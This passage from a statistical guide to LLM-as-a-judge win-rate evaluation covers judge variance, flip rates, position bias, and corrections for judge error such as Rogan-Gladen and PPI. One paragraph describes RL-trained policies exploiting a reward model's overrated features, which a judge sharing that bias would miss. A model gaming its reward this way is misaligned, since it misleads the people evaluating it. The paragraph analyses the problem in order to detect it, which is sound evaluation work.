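With S = 0.17 and a judge variance of 0.08, M\* is 0.69 when a new prompt costs as much as a judge call, so the team should call the judge once per pair and spend the rest of the budget on more prompts. A second call reduces the variance for a given budget only if a new prompt costs more than 4.25 times as much as a judge call, and a third only if it costs more than about 13 times as much. When a new prompt costs 20 times as much, three calls per pair give a variance 14% lower than one call for the same money.

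Prompts from an existing list cost almost nothing, so one call per prompt is usually best as long as the list has unused prompts. Prompts that experts have to write can cost far more than a call to a language model, so several calls per prompt make sense. If the judges are people, a judgment usually costs more than a prompt.

If the evaluator can also choose the number of response pairs, the same method gives

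$$K^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{pair}}}\cdot\frac{s^2_{\text{response}}}{s^2_{\text{prompt}}}},\qquad M^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{pair}}}{c_{\text{call}}}\cdot\frac{s^2_{\text{judge}}}{s^2_{\text{response}}}}$$

where the c terms are the costs of writing a prompt, generating a pair of responses and calling the judge. (If K\* comes out below 1, the evaluator uses one pair and the earlier formula for M.) The cost of writing a prompt no longer affects M, because the alternative to another call is now a new response pair. Generating two short responses often costs about as much as having a large model read them, in which case a second call on the same pair is rarely the best use of money.

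The balance also depends on how similar the models are. *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, a 2023 power analysis of the tradeoff between the number of items and the number of responses per item, found that comparing very similar models takes more annotators than projects typically use. The variance formula suggests a reason. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, q is close to one half, so the judge variance is near its maximum.

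### Evidence from accuracy benchmarks

The sizes of these components are better known for benchmarks with right answers. Wang measured them in more than 100,000 comparisons between models, using "data noise" for variation from the choice of questions and "prediction noise" for variation among a model's answers to the same question. In a paired comparison, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise.

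Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and for two typical models with accuracies near 50%, Wang gives these figures:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, average of many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
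| Paired, average of many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the noise from shared difficulty and averaging removes the prediction noise, so using only one of them leaves a large source of noise.

Another of Wang's examples is closer to the research team's situation because it compares two training runs started from the same checkpoint. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, one run led the other by 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis with one attempt per task. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead grew to 3.5 standard errors.

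The variance formula predicts nearly the same improvement. The standard error from the data was about one sixth of that from the predictions, so the data variance was about 1/36 of the prediction variance. In units of the prediction variance, averaging five attempts reduces the total variance from 1 + 1/36 to 1/5 + 1/36, a factor of 4.5. The standard error therefore falls by a factor of 2.1, which would raise 1.7 to 3.6. However, consecutive checkpoints are slightly different models, so the averaged result describes a stretch of training rather than one finished policy.

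All of these scores record whether an answer was correct, and Wang notes that the findings have not been tested on other kinds of evaluation. The main argument should still apply to head-to-head comparisons between similar policies. If two policies come from the same starting model, each will probably win some of the time on most prompts. The average q then stays near one half across prompts, so the prompt variance is small and repeats help a lot.

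But the prompt variance can also be large. One policy may reliably write better code and worse letters, or the judge may reliably prefer its longer responses to one type of question. A win rate also includes judge variance, which a benchmark with an answer key doesn't have. The team therefore needs its own pilot to estimate the variance components and can't take them from HumanEval.

Sampling temperature also affects which kind of noise dominates. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, it was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, although the total was about the same. Win rates near 50% must behave similarly, because their variance components always add up to ¼. Lowering the policies' temperature to reduce response variance would also change what the team is evaluating, since users would normally get responses at the higher temperature.

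### How often judges change their verdicts

Studies that call a judge repeatedly on stored responses reach very different conclusions about its consistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used 29 tasks, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the order of the responses randomized. The flip rate of a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

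$$\text{flip rate}=1-\frac{\max(n_A,\,n_B,\,n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here n<sub>A</sub>, n<sub>B</sub> and n<sub>tie</sub> count the three possible verdicts among N calls.

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had flip rates above 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. If there are no ties, a mean of 13.6% corresponds to a judge variance between 0.07 and 0.12, depending on how unevenly the flips are spread across pairs, so the 0.08 used above is realistic for judges like these.

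The study also measured how many votes it takes to recover the majority verdict of all 50 calls. One vote matched that verdict 86.6% of the time, and 11 votes were enough for 95% agreement on average. On the 15 least stable tasks, even 50 votes fell short of 95%. Because the verdict is the judge's own majority, agreement with it does not show whether the judge was right.

An evaluator who only wants a win rate doesn't need 11 votes per pair. In the example with a judge variance of 0.08, going from one call to 11 cuts the variance of the win rate by 29%, whereas using 11 times as many prompts would cut it by 91%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* warns that a 100-question benchmark would have 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run, but these largely cancel out in the win rate because they go in both directions. With a judge variance of 0.08, the win rate on 100 prompts has a standard deviation of 2.8 points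 across identical re-runs.

A larger study found much steadier judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero. For 16 of them, they repeated the evaluation three to five times, showing each pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, the average retest reliability, which measures how well a judge agrees with itself across runs, was 0.943.

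Two of the most consistent judges also had a strong position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but its choices were 19.2 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Repeated calls in the same order can't detect this bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable even though its choices would carry no information about which response was better.

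### Why the two studies disagree

Temperature explains part of the gap. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated its test at temperature zero, with ten calls per pair, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found low consistency with sampling turned on. They ran three open-weight judges three times each on conversations from MT-Bench, where Norman and colleagues had found high reliability. Agreement across runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.265 for Llama 3.1 to 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of pairs. If every change were between a win and a loss, this would imply a judge variance of 0.13, about half of the ¼. Changes to or from a tie are smaller, so the true value is somewhat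 lower. The two studies used different judges, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

The closeness of the responses matters as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately chose competitive pairs, whose average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, while MT-Bench includes models of very different strength. Feng and colleagues isolated this effect by comparing their hard set, the six answers from one model, with an easy set of answers from six models of different ability. The judges saw each pair in both orders. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 7.2% on the easy set to 25.0% on the hard one. (Their abstract gives nearly a quarter for GPT-5 too, but their detailed results show 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.)

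A judge's published reliability is usually measured on a mixture of strong and weak models. The research team's two policies will produce pairs more like the hard set, so the published figure will tend to overstate the judge's consistency in the team's comparison.

The studies also count different things as inconsistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* randomized response order between calls, so its flip rate includes changes caused by order. Norman and colleagues report order effects separately. When they swapped the responses, the verdict changed for a median of 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels reflect objective correctness. For GPT-4o-mini, the shares were 12.7% and 38.0%.

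Setting the temperature to zero makes the judge more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. If the judge would choose A's response 55% of the time with sampling, it may choose A on every call at temperature zero, so repeated calls would no longer show that the preference is weak.

Haldar and Hockenmaier offer weak evidence for their claim that turning off sampling reduces judges' accuracy. On SummaC, a set of summaries that people labeled faithful or unfaithful to the original text, the judges' accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points below their average with sampling. Each drop was no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

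### Averaging verdicts or taking a majority

An evaluator with several verdicts per pair can average them or take the majority verdict. Averaging estimates the probability that the judge prefers A's response on a random prompt, while majority voting estimates the share of prompts on which the judge prefers A more often than not.

If the judge prefers A with probability 60% on every prompt, averaging the verdicts gives an expected win rate of 60% for any number of calls. Taking the majority verdict on each prompt gives 65% with three calls, 75% with 11, and close to 100% with a very large number. A paper that reports a majority win rate therefore has to give the number of votes, and readers can't compare that rate with a single-call win rate from another paper. Averaging and majority voting can also favor different policies, just as a judge's probabilities and its plain verdicts can.

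Majority voting also discards some of the precision gained from repeats. Each prompt still scores 0 or 1, so when the win rate is near 50%, the variance per prompt remains about ¼ however many calls the evaluator makes. Voting may widen the margin between the models, but it loses information about how one-sided each set of verdicts was, which averaging keeps.

The same distinction applies to the responses. Wang imagines two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities of 60% and 61%. With enough samples per question, the second model has the higher average score, but both score 100% if each submits its most common answer. With only one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. The appropriate method depends on how people will use the model.

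Majority voting is useful when each item needs the best single label, for example in training data. For the three judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested on SummaC, taking the majority of three runs raised agreement with the human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. For a win rate, averaging is the better default because the result means the same thing regardless of the number of calls.

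### Judging both orders

If an evaluator makes two calls per pair, the second should show the responses in the opposite order. Suppose the judge prefers A's response with probability q + β when it comes first and q − β when it comes second. If A always comes first, the win rate is too high by β, and more prompts don't help. The ensemble policy's whole margin of 4.0 points could come from a position bias much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Randomizing the order for each prompt removes the bias on average, and it costs nothing. Judging both orders removes it within each pair:

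$$\frac{(q+\beta)+(q-\beta)}{2}=q$$

Calling the judge once in each order also gives a slightly more precise result than two calls in random orders. The average of the two verdicts has variance (q(1 − q) − β²)/2, compared with q(1 − q)/2 for random orders.

This correction assumes that the judge favors one position equally for both policies. It also cannot recover information from pairs where position alone decides the verdict. Each policy wins once in those pairs, which amounts to a tie, so detecting the same difference in quality takes more prompts when the judge is strongly biased.

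The two verdicts on a pair form one cluster, so the evaluator averages them before calculating the standard error. Each prompt then scores 1 if A wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and ½ if the verdicts differ.

In the running example, suppose the team judges each pair of responses in both orders, and the ensemble policy wins both on 330 prompts, loses both on 265 and splits the remaining 210. Its win rate is again 54.0%. The standard deviation of the 805 scores is 0.428, so the standard error is 1.51 points, the 95% interval runs from 51.1% to 57.0%, and the p-value is 0.007. Treating the 1,610 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 1.24 points and a p-value of about 0.001.

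The standard error is lower than the 1.76 points from a single order, but the gain is modest for twice as many calls. Near 50%, the variance falls by the share of split pairs, here 26%. If only 9% of verdicts depended on order, as was typical on MT-Bench, it would fall by only 9%. The main reason to judge both orders is to remove the bias. A team limited to one call per pair should randomize the order and use the saved calls to judge more prompts.

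### Changing the judge or its instructions

All the repeats so far use the same judge with the same instructions. If the claim goes beyond that particular judge, the variance needs two more terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{s^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{s^2_{\text{response}}}{nK}+\frac{s^2_{\text{judge}}}{nKM}+\frac{\tau^2_{\text{judge}}}{J}+\frac{\tau^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}$$

J is the number of judge models and V the number of versions of the judging prompt. The first τ is the standard deviation of the win rates that different judges would give the same two policies on an unlimited supply of prompts. The second τ is the same standard deviation across versions of the judging prompt. Messing uses a longer version of this formula that adds terms for interactions, such as judges disagreeing only about certain items.

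The new terms do not shrink as n grows. Suppose win rates vary across judges with a standard deviation of 2 points, and wording makes no difference. With one judge, the standard error in the running example rises from 1.76 to 2.66 points, and the interval becomes 48.8% to 59.3%. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would be 2 points, and the minimum detectable difference would be 5.6 points.

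Messing estimated the variance components on safety ratings from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between judges about particular items for 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge's ratings for 12.4%. Wording on its own and repeated identical calls each contributed less than 0.5%.

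Messing projects that using three judges with three wordings each, instead of one judge with one wording, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and making eight calls for every combination of judge and wording would reduce the standard error by only another 5% and bring the total to 120 times the original cost.

These percentages describe ratings of single responses, so, like the MT-Bench percentage from Zhu and colleagues, they don't carry over to head-to-head win rates.

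Comparative data show that the problem does not disappear entirely. Messing took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena and had three judges assess each one with five versions of the instructions. A simulation then drew samples of matches and calculated ordinary 95% intervals using one judge and one version of the instructions. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000.

The simulation's true value was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording, so the 78% measures a failure only if the interval is meant to cover that average. A claim about a named judge with specific instructions estimates a different quantity. Messing cautions that the corrected intervals are too wide for the panel average because they allow for judges and wordings outside the panel, and recommends instead keeping the judges and wordings fixed and resampling only the matches.

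The research team faces the same choice if it adds two judges. Suppose the three judges put the ensemble policy at 51%, 54% and 57%. To make a claim about these three judges, the team averages their verdicts on each prompt and calculates the standard error from the 805 averages. A claim about judges in general rests on only three observations, one per judge. Their mean is 54%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to each side, from 46.5% to 61.5%.

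## Comparison with human labels: correcting a win rate for judge error

Even if three judges all favor the ensemble policy, they may share a preference that people don't have. More judge calls won't reveal it, so the research team needs human verdicts on some of the responses. From here on, the true win rate θ is the share of prompts on which people prefer the ensemble policy's response. A judge error is a verdict that differs from the human one. To keep the algebra short, we assume there are no ties.

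### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, whichever policy wrote the better response. The ensemble policy then wins when it deserves to and the judge is right, or when it doesn't and the judge is wrong. Its expected win rate p is

$$p=\theta(1-e)+(1-\theta)e\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(\theta-\tfrac12\right)$$

Judge error multiplies the margin by 1 − 2e but leaves the variance of a verdict near ¼, so the number of prompts needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

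With a judge error rate of e = 0.15, the margin over 50% shrinks to 70% of its true size, so the team needs about twice as many prompts (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04). A true win rate of 54% appears as 52.8%, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,500 prompts instead of 1,230. With 805 prompts, power falls from 62% to 35%.

If people have no preference between the policies, random judge errors leave p at 50% for any e, and the false-positive rate stays at 5%. If the team knew that e was 0.15, it could divide its observed margin by 0.7 to get a win rate of 55.8%, with an interval from 50.8% to 60.7%. The p-value would stay at 0.022, because the standard error grows by the same factor as the margin. The team can't get e from the flip rate, because a judge can make the same mistake on every call.

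### Errors that favor one model

Now suppose the judge is right on 90% of the prompts where people prefer the ensemble policy, but on only 80% of those where they prefer its rival. Medical statisticians call the first rate the sensitivity, q<sub>1</sub>, and the second the specificity, q<sub>0</sub>. The expected win rate is

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

When the two policies are equally good, this judge is wrong 15% of the time, like the previous one, but it gives the ensemble policy a win rate of 55%. On 805 prompts, the team would find a significant difference about 81% of the time even then. The judge can also reverse a result by turning a true win rate of 46% into 52.2%.

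Adding prompts narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value. With 20,000 prompts, the interval would run from about 54.3% to 55.7%, and the false positive would be practically certain.

Such errors arise when one policy's responses have more of a quality the judge overvalues. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* constructs an example in which a developer changes a system's instructions to make its feedback plainer and shorter. The true improvement is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the judge rewards length. On 60 items, the difference estimated from the judge's scores is −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After a correction based on 15 human-labeled items per version, the estimate is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

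The judge in this example agreed closely with the human ratings overall (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), which many papers would accept as validation. High agreement limits the number of errors but doesn't show whether they favor one side. In one of the study's simulations with binary verdicts, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) produced false positives about 37% of the time.

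Policies trained against a reward model are especially prone to this problem. Reinforcement learning can raise the predicted reward by favoring responses that the reward model overrates. If the judge overrates the same responses, its errors favor the policy that produces them most often. The win rate measured by the judge could then keep rising with the training reward, and the evaluation would fail to detect reward overoptimization.

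Shared tastes are plausible because developers use verdicts from language-model judges both to compare models and to build rewards for reinforcement learning (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that over-reliance on a single judge skews benchmarks toward that judge's style, but does not measure this effect.

In the running example, even the direction of the error is unclear. If the judge and the single reward model both overrate long responses and the ensemble reduces this bias, the judge's errors favor the single-model policy and understate the ensemble's benefit. But reward models trained on the same preference data can all overrate long responses. An ensemble of them would not reduce the bias, and its policy might exploit it just as much.

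### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for p to recover the true win rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

Suppose the team estimates the two rates by having both people and the judge compare responses to 200 further prompts of the same kind. People prefer the ensemble policy on 100 of them, and the judge agrees on 90 of those. On the other 100, the judge agrees on 80. The corrected win rate for the original 805 prompts is (0.540 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 48.6%, so the ensemble policy no longer leads.

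Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges. (This is a different Lee from the one who calculated how many human votes a comparison needs.) Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both error rates. With m<sub>1</sub> calibration prompts on which people prefer the first model and m<sub>0</sub> on which they prefer the second, the variance is approximately

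$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{s^2_p+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,s^2_0+\hat\theta^2\,s^2_1}{D^2}$$

D is the denominator of the correction, which is 0.70 for this judge. The s² terms are the squared standard errors of the judge's win rate, specificity and sensitivity. For example, s²<sub>0</sub> is q<sub>0</sub>(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)/m<sub>0</sub>.

For the team's data, the standard error is 4.4 points and the 95% interval runs from 40.0% to 57.2%. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration rate, and about two of each to the win rate, which improves coverage on small samples. Here the adjustment has little effect, and the lower end moves to 39.6%.

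The interval is wide because the correction divides by 0.7, the number of points the judge's win rate moves when the true win rate moves by 1 point. This multiplies every error by 1/0.7. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the multiplier would be 5. If they added up to 1, the judge would pick the ensemble policy equally often regardless of which responses people prefer, and the true win rate could not be recovered from its verdicts.

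Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. The corrected interval had coverage close to 95%, while the uncorrected interval had almost none except at a few true values where the two kinds of judge error cancelled out.

They also ask how to divide a fixed number of human labels between the two outcomes. Their rule starts with a pilot of about ten labels for each, then sets

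$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}$$

This rule puts more labels where the judge makes more errors. For the research team, it gives a split of 109 to 91, which would narrow the interval by less than 1%. The rule is also hard to apply to new comparisons, because nobody knows which response people will prefer until the pair has been labeled. It is more useful when the win rate is very lopsided and a set of labels already exists.

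On Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, the correction reduced the bias of GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for every model. The 95% intervals had coverage of 95% to 99% and were 18 to 27 points wide. The correction's effect on rankings depended on the judge. With Gemini-3-Flash, Lee and colleagues recovered the exact human ranking in none of 100 random splits of the data before correction and in 37 after it. With GPT-4.1, correction lowered the number from 86 to 46, because the judge already had the order nearly right and the estimated error rates added noise. When they used 40% of the data for calibration instead of 10%, correction raised GPT-4.1's number from 61 to 75.

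### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate error rates. The evaluator starts from the judge's average and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labeled prompts:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(H_j-J_j)$$

Here J is the judge's verdict, H is the human verdict, n is the number of prompts in the judge's average and m is the number of labeled prompts. On the team's 200 labeled prompts, the judge gave the ensemble policy 110 wins (90 correct and 20 incorrect) and people gave it 100, so the average of H − J is −5.0 points. The corrected win rate is 54.0 − 5.0 = 49.0%.

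If the labeled prompts are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second average subtracts, on average, any bias the judge adds to the first. A bad judge increases the variance, which is Var(J)/n + Var(H − J)/m. If the judge often disagrees with people, the second term can exceed Var(H)/m, the variance from using the human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge a weight λ:

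$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}H_j+\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}J_j\right)$$

A weight of 0 gives the human average alone, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The evaluator uses the labeled prompts to estimate the best weight, which is Cov(H, J) / [(1 + m/n) Var(J)].

For plain wins and losses, a simpler calculation shows what the correction does. People preferred the ensemble policy on 81.8% of the 110 labeled prompts where the judge preferred it, and on 11.1% of the other 90. Over all 1,005 prompts, the judge gave the ensemble policy 545 wins and 460 losses. Counting each win as 0.818 and each loss as 0.111 gives a win rate of 49.5%, the same as PPI++.

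| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 805 prompts | 54.0% | 1.8 points | 50.6% to 57.5% |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 50.0% | 3.5 points | 43.1% to 56.9% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 48.6% | 4.4 points | 40.0% to 57.2% |
| PPI | 49.0% | 3.2 points | 42.7% to 55.4% |
| PPI++ | 49.5% | 2.7 points | 44.1% to 54.8% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest in the table, but only because it leaves out judge error. With these labels, the team can no longer claim that people prefer the ensemble policy, but it can't claim equality either, since even the PPI++ interval includes a 4-point advantage.

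### A test on Claude Opus 4 comparisons

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on Chatbot Arena votes. People preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.5 Flash in 52.3% of 493 votes, to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 49.6% of 414, and to Qwen3-235B in 45.1% of 494. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same responses.

A random 10% of each set served as the calibration set, and the judges' verdicts on the other 90% as the test set. Chen and colleagues repeated the split 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals:

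| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0% to nearly 100% | Not reported |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

The judge-only intervals had 0% coverage for three of the six combinations of judge and opponent: GPT-4o-mini on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both judges on Qwen3. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini had an estimated sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 50%, meaning it chose Claude in half the matches that people gave to Gemini.

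The judge's bias is real, but coverage of 0% and 100% is more extreme than an evaluator would see on fresh data. Every split reuses the same few hundred matches, and any two test sets overlap heavily, so the judge's win rate hardly changes from one split to the next. Its interval therefore contains the human win rate in nearly every split or in almost none.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For plain wins and losses, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest possible variance without further assumptions. Two other estimators they tested, one based on maximum likelihood, have the same large-sample variance as PPI++ and gave confidence intervals of about the same width.

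The comparison omits the simplest alternative, using the human labels alone. The calibration sets had about 41 to 49 labels. By the usual formula, that many labels near an even split give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. These judges added little because they agreed with people too rarely.

### When a correction beats human labels alone

For Rogan-Gladen, collecting more labels doesn't change the answer. Suppose the judge is right with probability q for both policies, the true win rate is near 50%, and judge calls are free and unlimited. With m human labels split evenly between the two outcomes, the corrected estimate has variance q(1 − q)/(m(2q − 1)²), while the human labels alone have variance 1/(4m). The m cancels from the comparison, which leaves

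$$(2q-1)^2>\tfrac12\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad q>0.854$$

If a judge agrees with people less than 85.4% of the time, the corrected win rate is less precise than an estimate from the human calibration labels alone, however many labels there are. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Arena matches, and none reached this threshold. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

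Under the same assumptions, PPI is more precise than human labels alone if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time, because the variance of H − J then falls below ¼. PPI++ has no fixed threshold. *PPI++* describes the weighting as "essentially never worse" than using human labels alone, but the mathematical guarantee applies to large samples.

When there are few human labels, PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone, because the evaluator also has to estimate λ from them and the error in that estimate can outweigh the benefit of using the judge. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data and unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ with m human labels improves on those labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human is above 1/√(m − 2). At the running example's correlation of 0.7, five labels are enough. The judges in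 the Claude–Qwen3 comparison had an estimated correlation of only about 0.14, which requires just over 50 labels, and the calibration set had 49.

Mani and colleagues also show that using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the win rate introduces some bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. To address this, they choose λ on half the labels, estimate the win rate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This doubles the number of labels needed to break even.

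To plan a study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* converts human labels into an effective number. If people label m of N prompts and the judge assesses all of them, PPI++ is about as precise as

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human verdicts. The team's 200 labels on 1,005 prompts, with ρ² = 0.49, are worth about 330. The study recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about 1.5. Below 0.2, it considers the judge not worth using. If the judge's errors are balanced and the win rate is near 50%, these thresholds correspond to agreement rates of about 82% and 72%.

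Thirty labels may be enough for a stable correction, but they are far too few to detect a small margin. Detecting a true win rate of 54% with 80% power using PPI++, with ρ² = 0.5 and unlimited judge verdicts, still takes about 610 human labels, half the number needed without a judge. Once the team corrects for judge error, the number of human labels limits precision, and additional judge calls soon stop helping.

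### When the calibration prompts differ from the test prompts

Teams often calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for later comparisons. This is safe only if the reused quantity stays the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction reuses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, while PPI reuses the average difference between human and judge verdicts. That difference depends on the true win rate as well as on the judge, so it can change between comparisons.

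Suppose the judge again has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, but people prefer the first model on 70% of the calibration prompts and only 50% of the test prompts. On the calibration prompts, the judge gives the model a 69% win rate, so PPI adds 1 point. Adding the same point on the test prompts turns the judge's 55% into 56%, though the true rate is 50%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70, which is 50%. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations and consider this robustness the main reason to accept Rogan-Gladen's wider intervals.

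If the judge's error rates change as well, both corrections fail. A judge that overrates long responses will have different error rates when comparing two terse models than when comparing a terse model with a wordy one. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity ranged from 44% to 74% across Claude's three opponents, although each estimate rests on few labels. A judge's error rates on older models are therefore weak evidence of its error rates on a new policy, particularly one trained to exploit a reward model.

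Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its estimator for judges whose accuracy varies across the test set. Both methods require the evaluator to know which property affects the judge's accuracy. The evaluator doesn't need to know this if humans label a random sample of the current evaluation's response pairs, because PPI then works without any assumption about the judge's errors.

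The team should also avoid using those labels to develop the judge. If it adjusts the judge's instructions until the verdicts match the labels, the judge will make fewer errors on the labeled pairs than on the others, and the correction will be too small.

### When the human labels are noisy

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that evaluators have settled their disagreements beforehand. For preferences, whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the team wants to estimate. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the ensemble policy's response, θ includes disagreement between people, so one vote per prompt from varied annotators is a valid label.

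If θ is instead the win rate based on the verdicts careful experts would reach, hurried annotators' errors remain after the correction. With random mistakes on 10% of labels, PPI turns a true win rate of 54% into 53.2% on average, because the margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8. Rogan-Gladen gives the same result when the calibration and test prompts are alike. When they differ, it is no longer robust, because the measured sensitivity and specificity depend partly on how often careful experts would prefer each model on the calibration prompts.

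Noisy labels also lower a good judge's measured accuracy. If individual annotators disagree with the expert verdict 15% of the time, a judge that always gave the expert verdict would agree with their labels only 85% of the time, just below the Rogan-Gladen threshold. If the annotators overrate long responses, the corrected win rate will also be biased toward the policy that writes longer responses.

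### Ranking more than two models

With more than two models, an evaluator can correct every pairwise win rate, but the order of the models then depends on many uncertain estimates. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues) gives each model a set of possible ranks instead of a single position. The method combines many comparisons by a language-model judge with a small number that people have also judged. The sets together contain every model's true rank with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. For example, two models might each be placed in ranks 1 to 2 and a third in ranks 3 to 5.

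In experiments, rank sets based only on the judge were small but contained errors. Adding a few human comparisons made the sets correct but larger. These sets were still smaller and more accurate than sets based on the human comparisons alone.

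## Repeated training runs: how many seeds a claim about a method needs

Even after correcting for judge error, the research team has compared only one policy from each method. Its claim is about the methods, and each method could have produced a different policy with a different training seed.

Suppose the team trains R policies with each method, matches them into R separate pairs, and judges every pair on the same n prompts. The average win rate then has variance

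$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{\tau^2}{R}+\frac{s^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{s^2_{\text{rest}}}{nR}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation, across pairs of runs, of the win rate each pair would get on unlimited prompts. The second term comes from prompts that favor the same method in every pair. The third comes from noise specific to each pair's verdicts, which includes variation in the sampled responses, the judge calls, and prompts that happen to suit one particular run. Near a 50% win rate, s²<sub>prompt</sub> and s²<sub>rest</sub> add up to about ¼.

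Adding prompts shrinks the last two terms but not τ²/R. If τ is 2 percentage points, then with one pair of runs and 625 prompts, training contributes as much variance as everything else combined (0.02² = 0.25/625).

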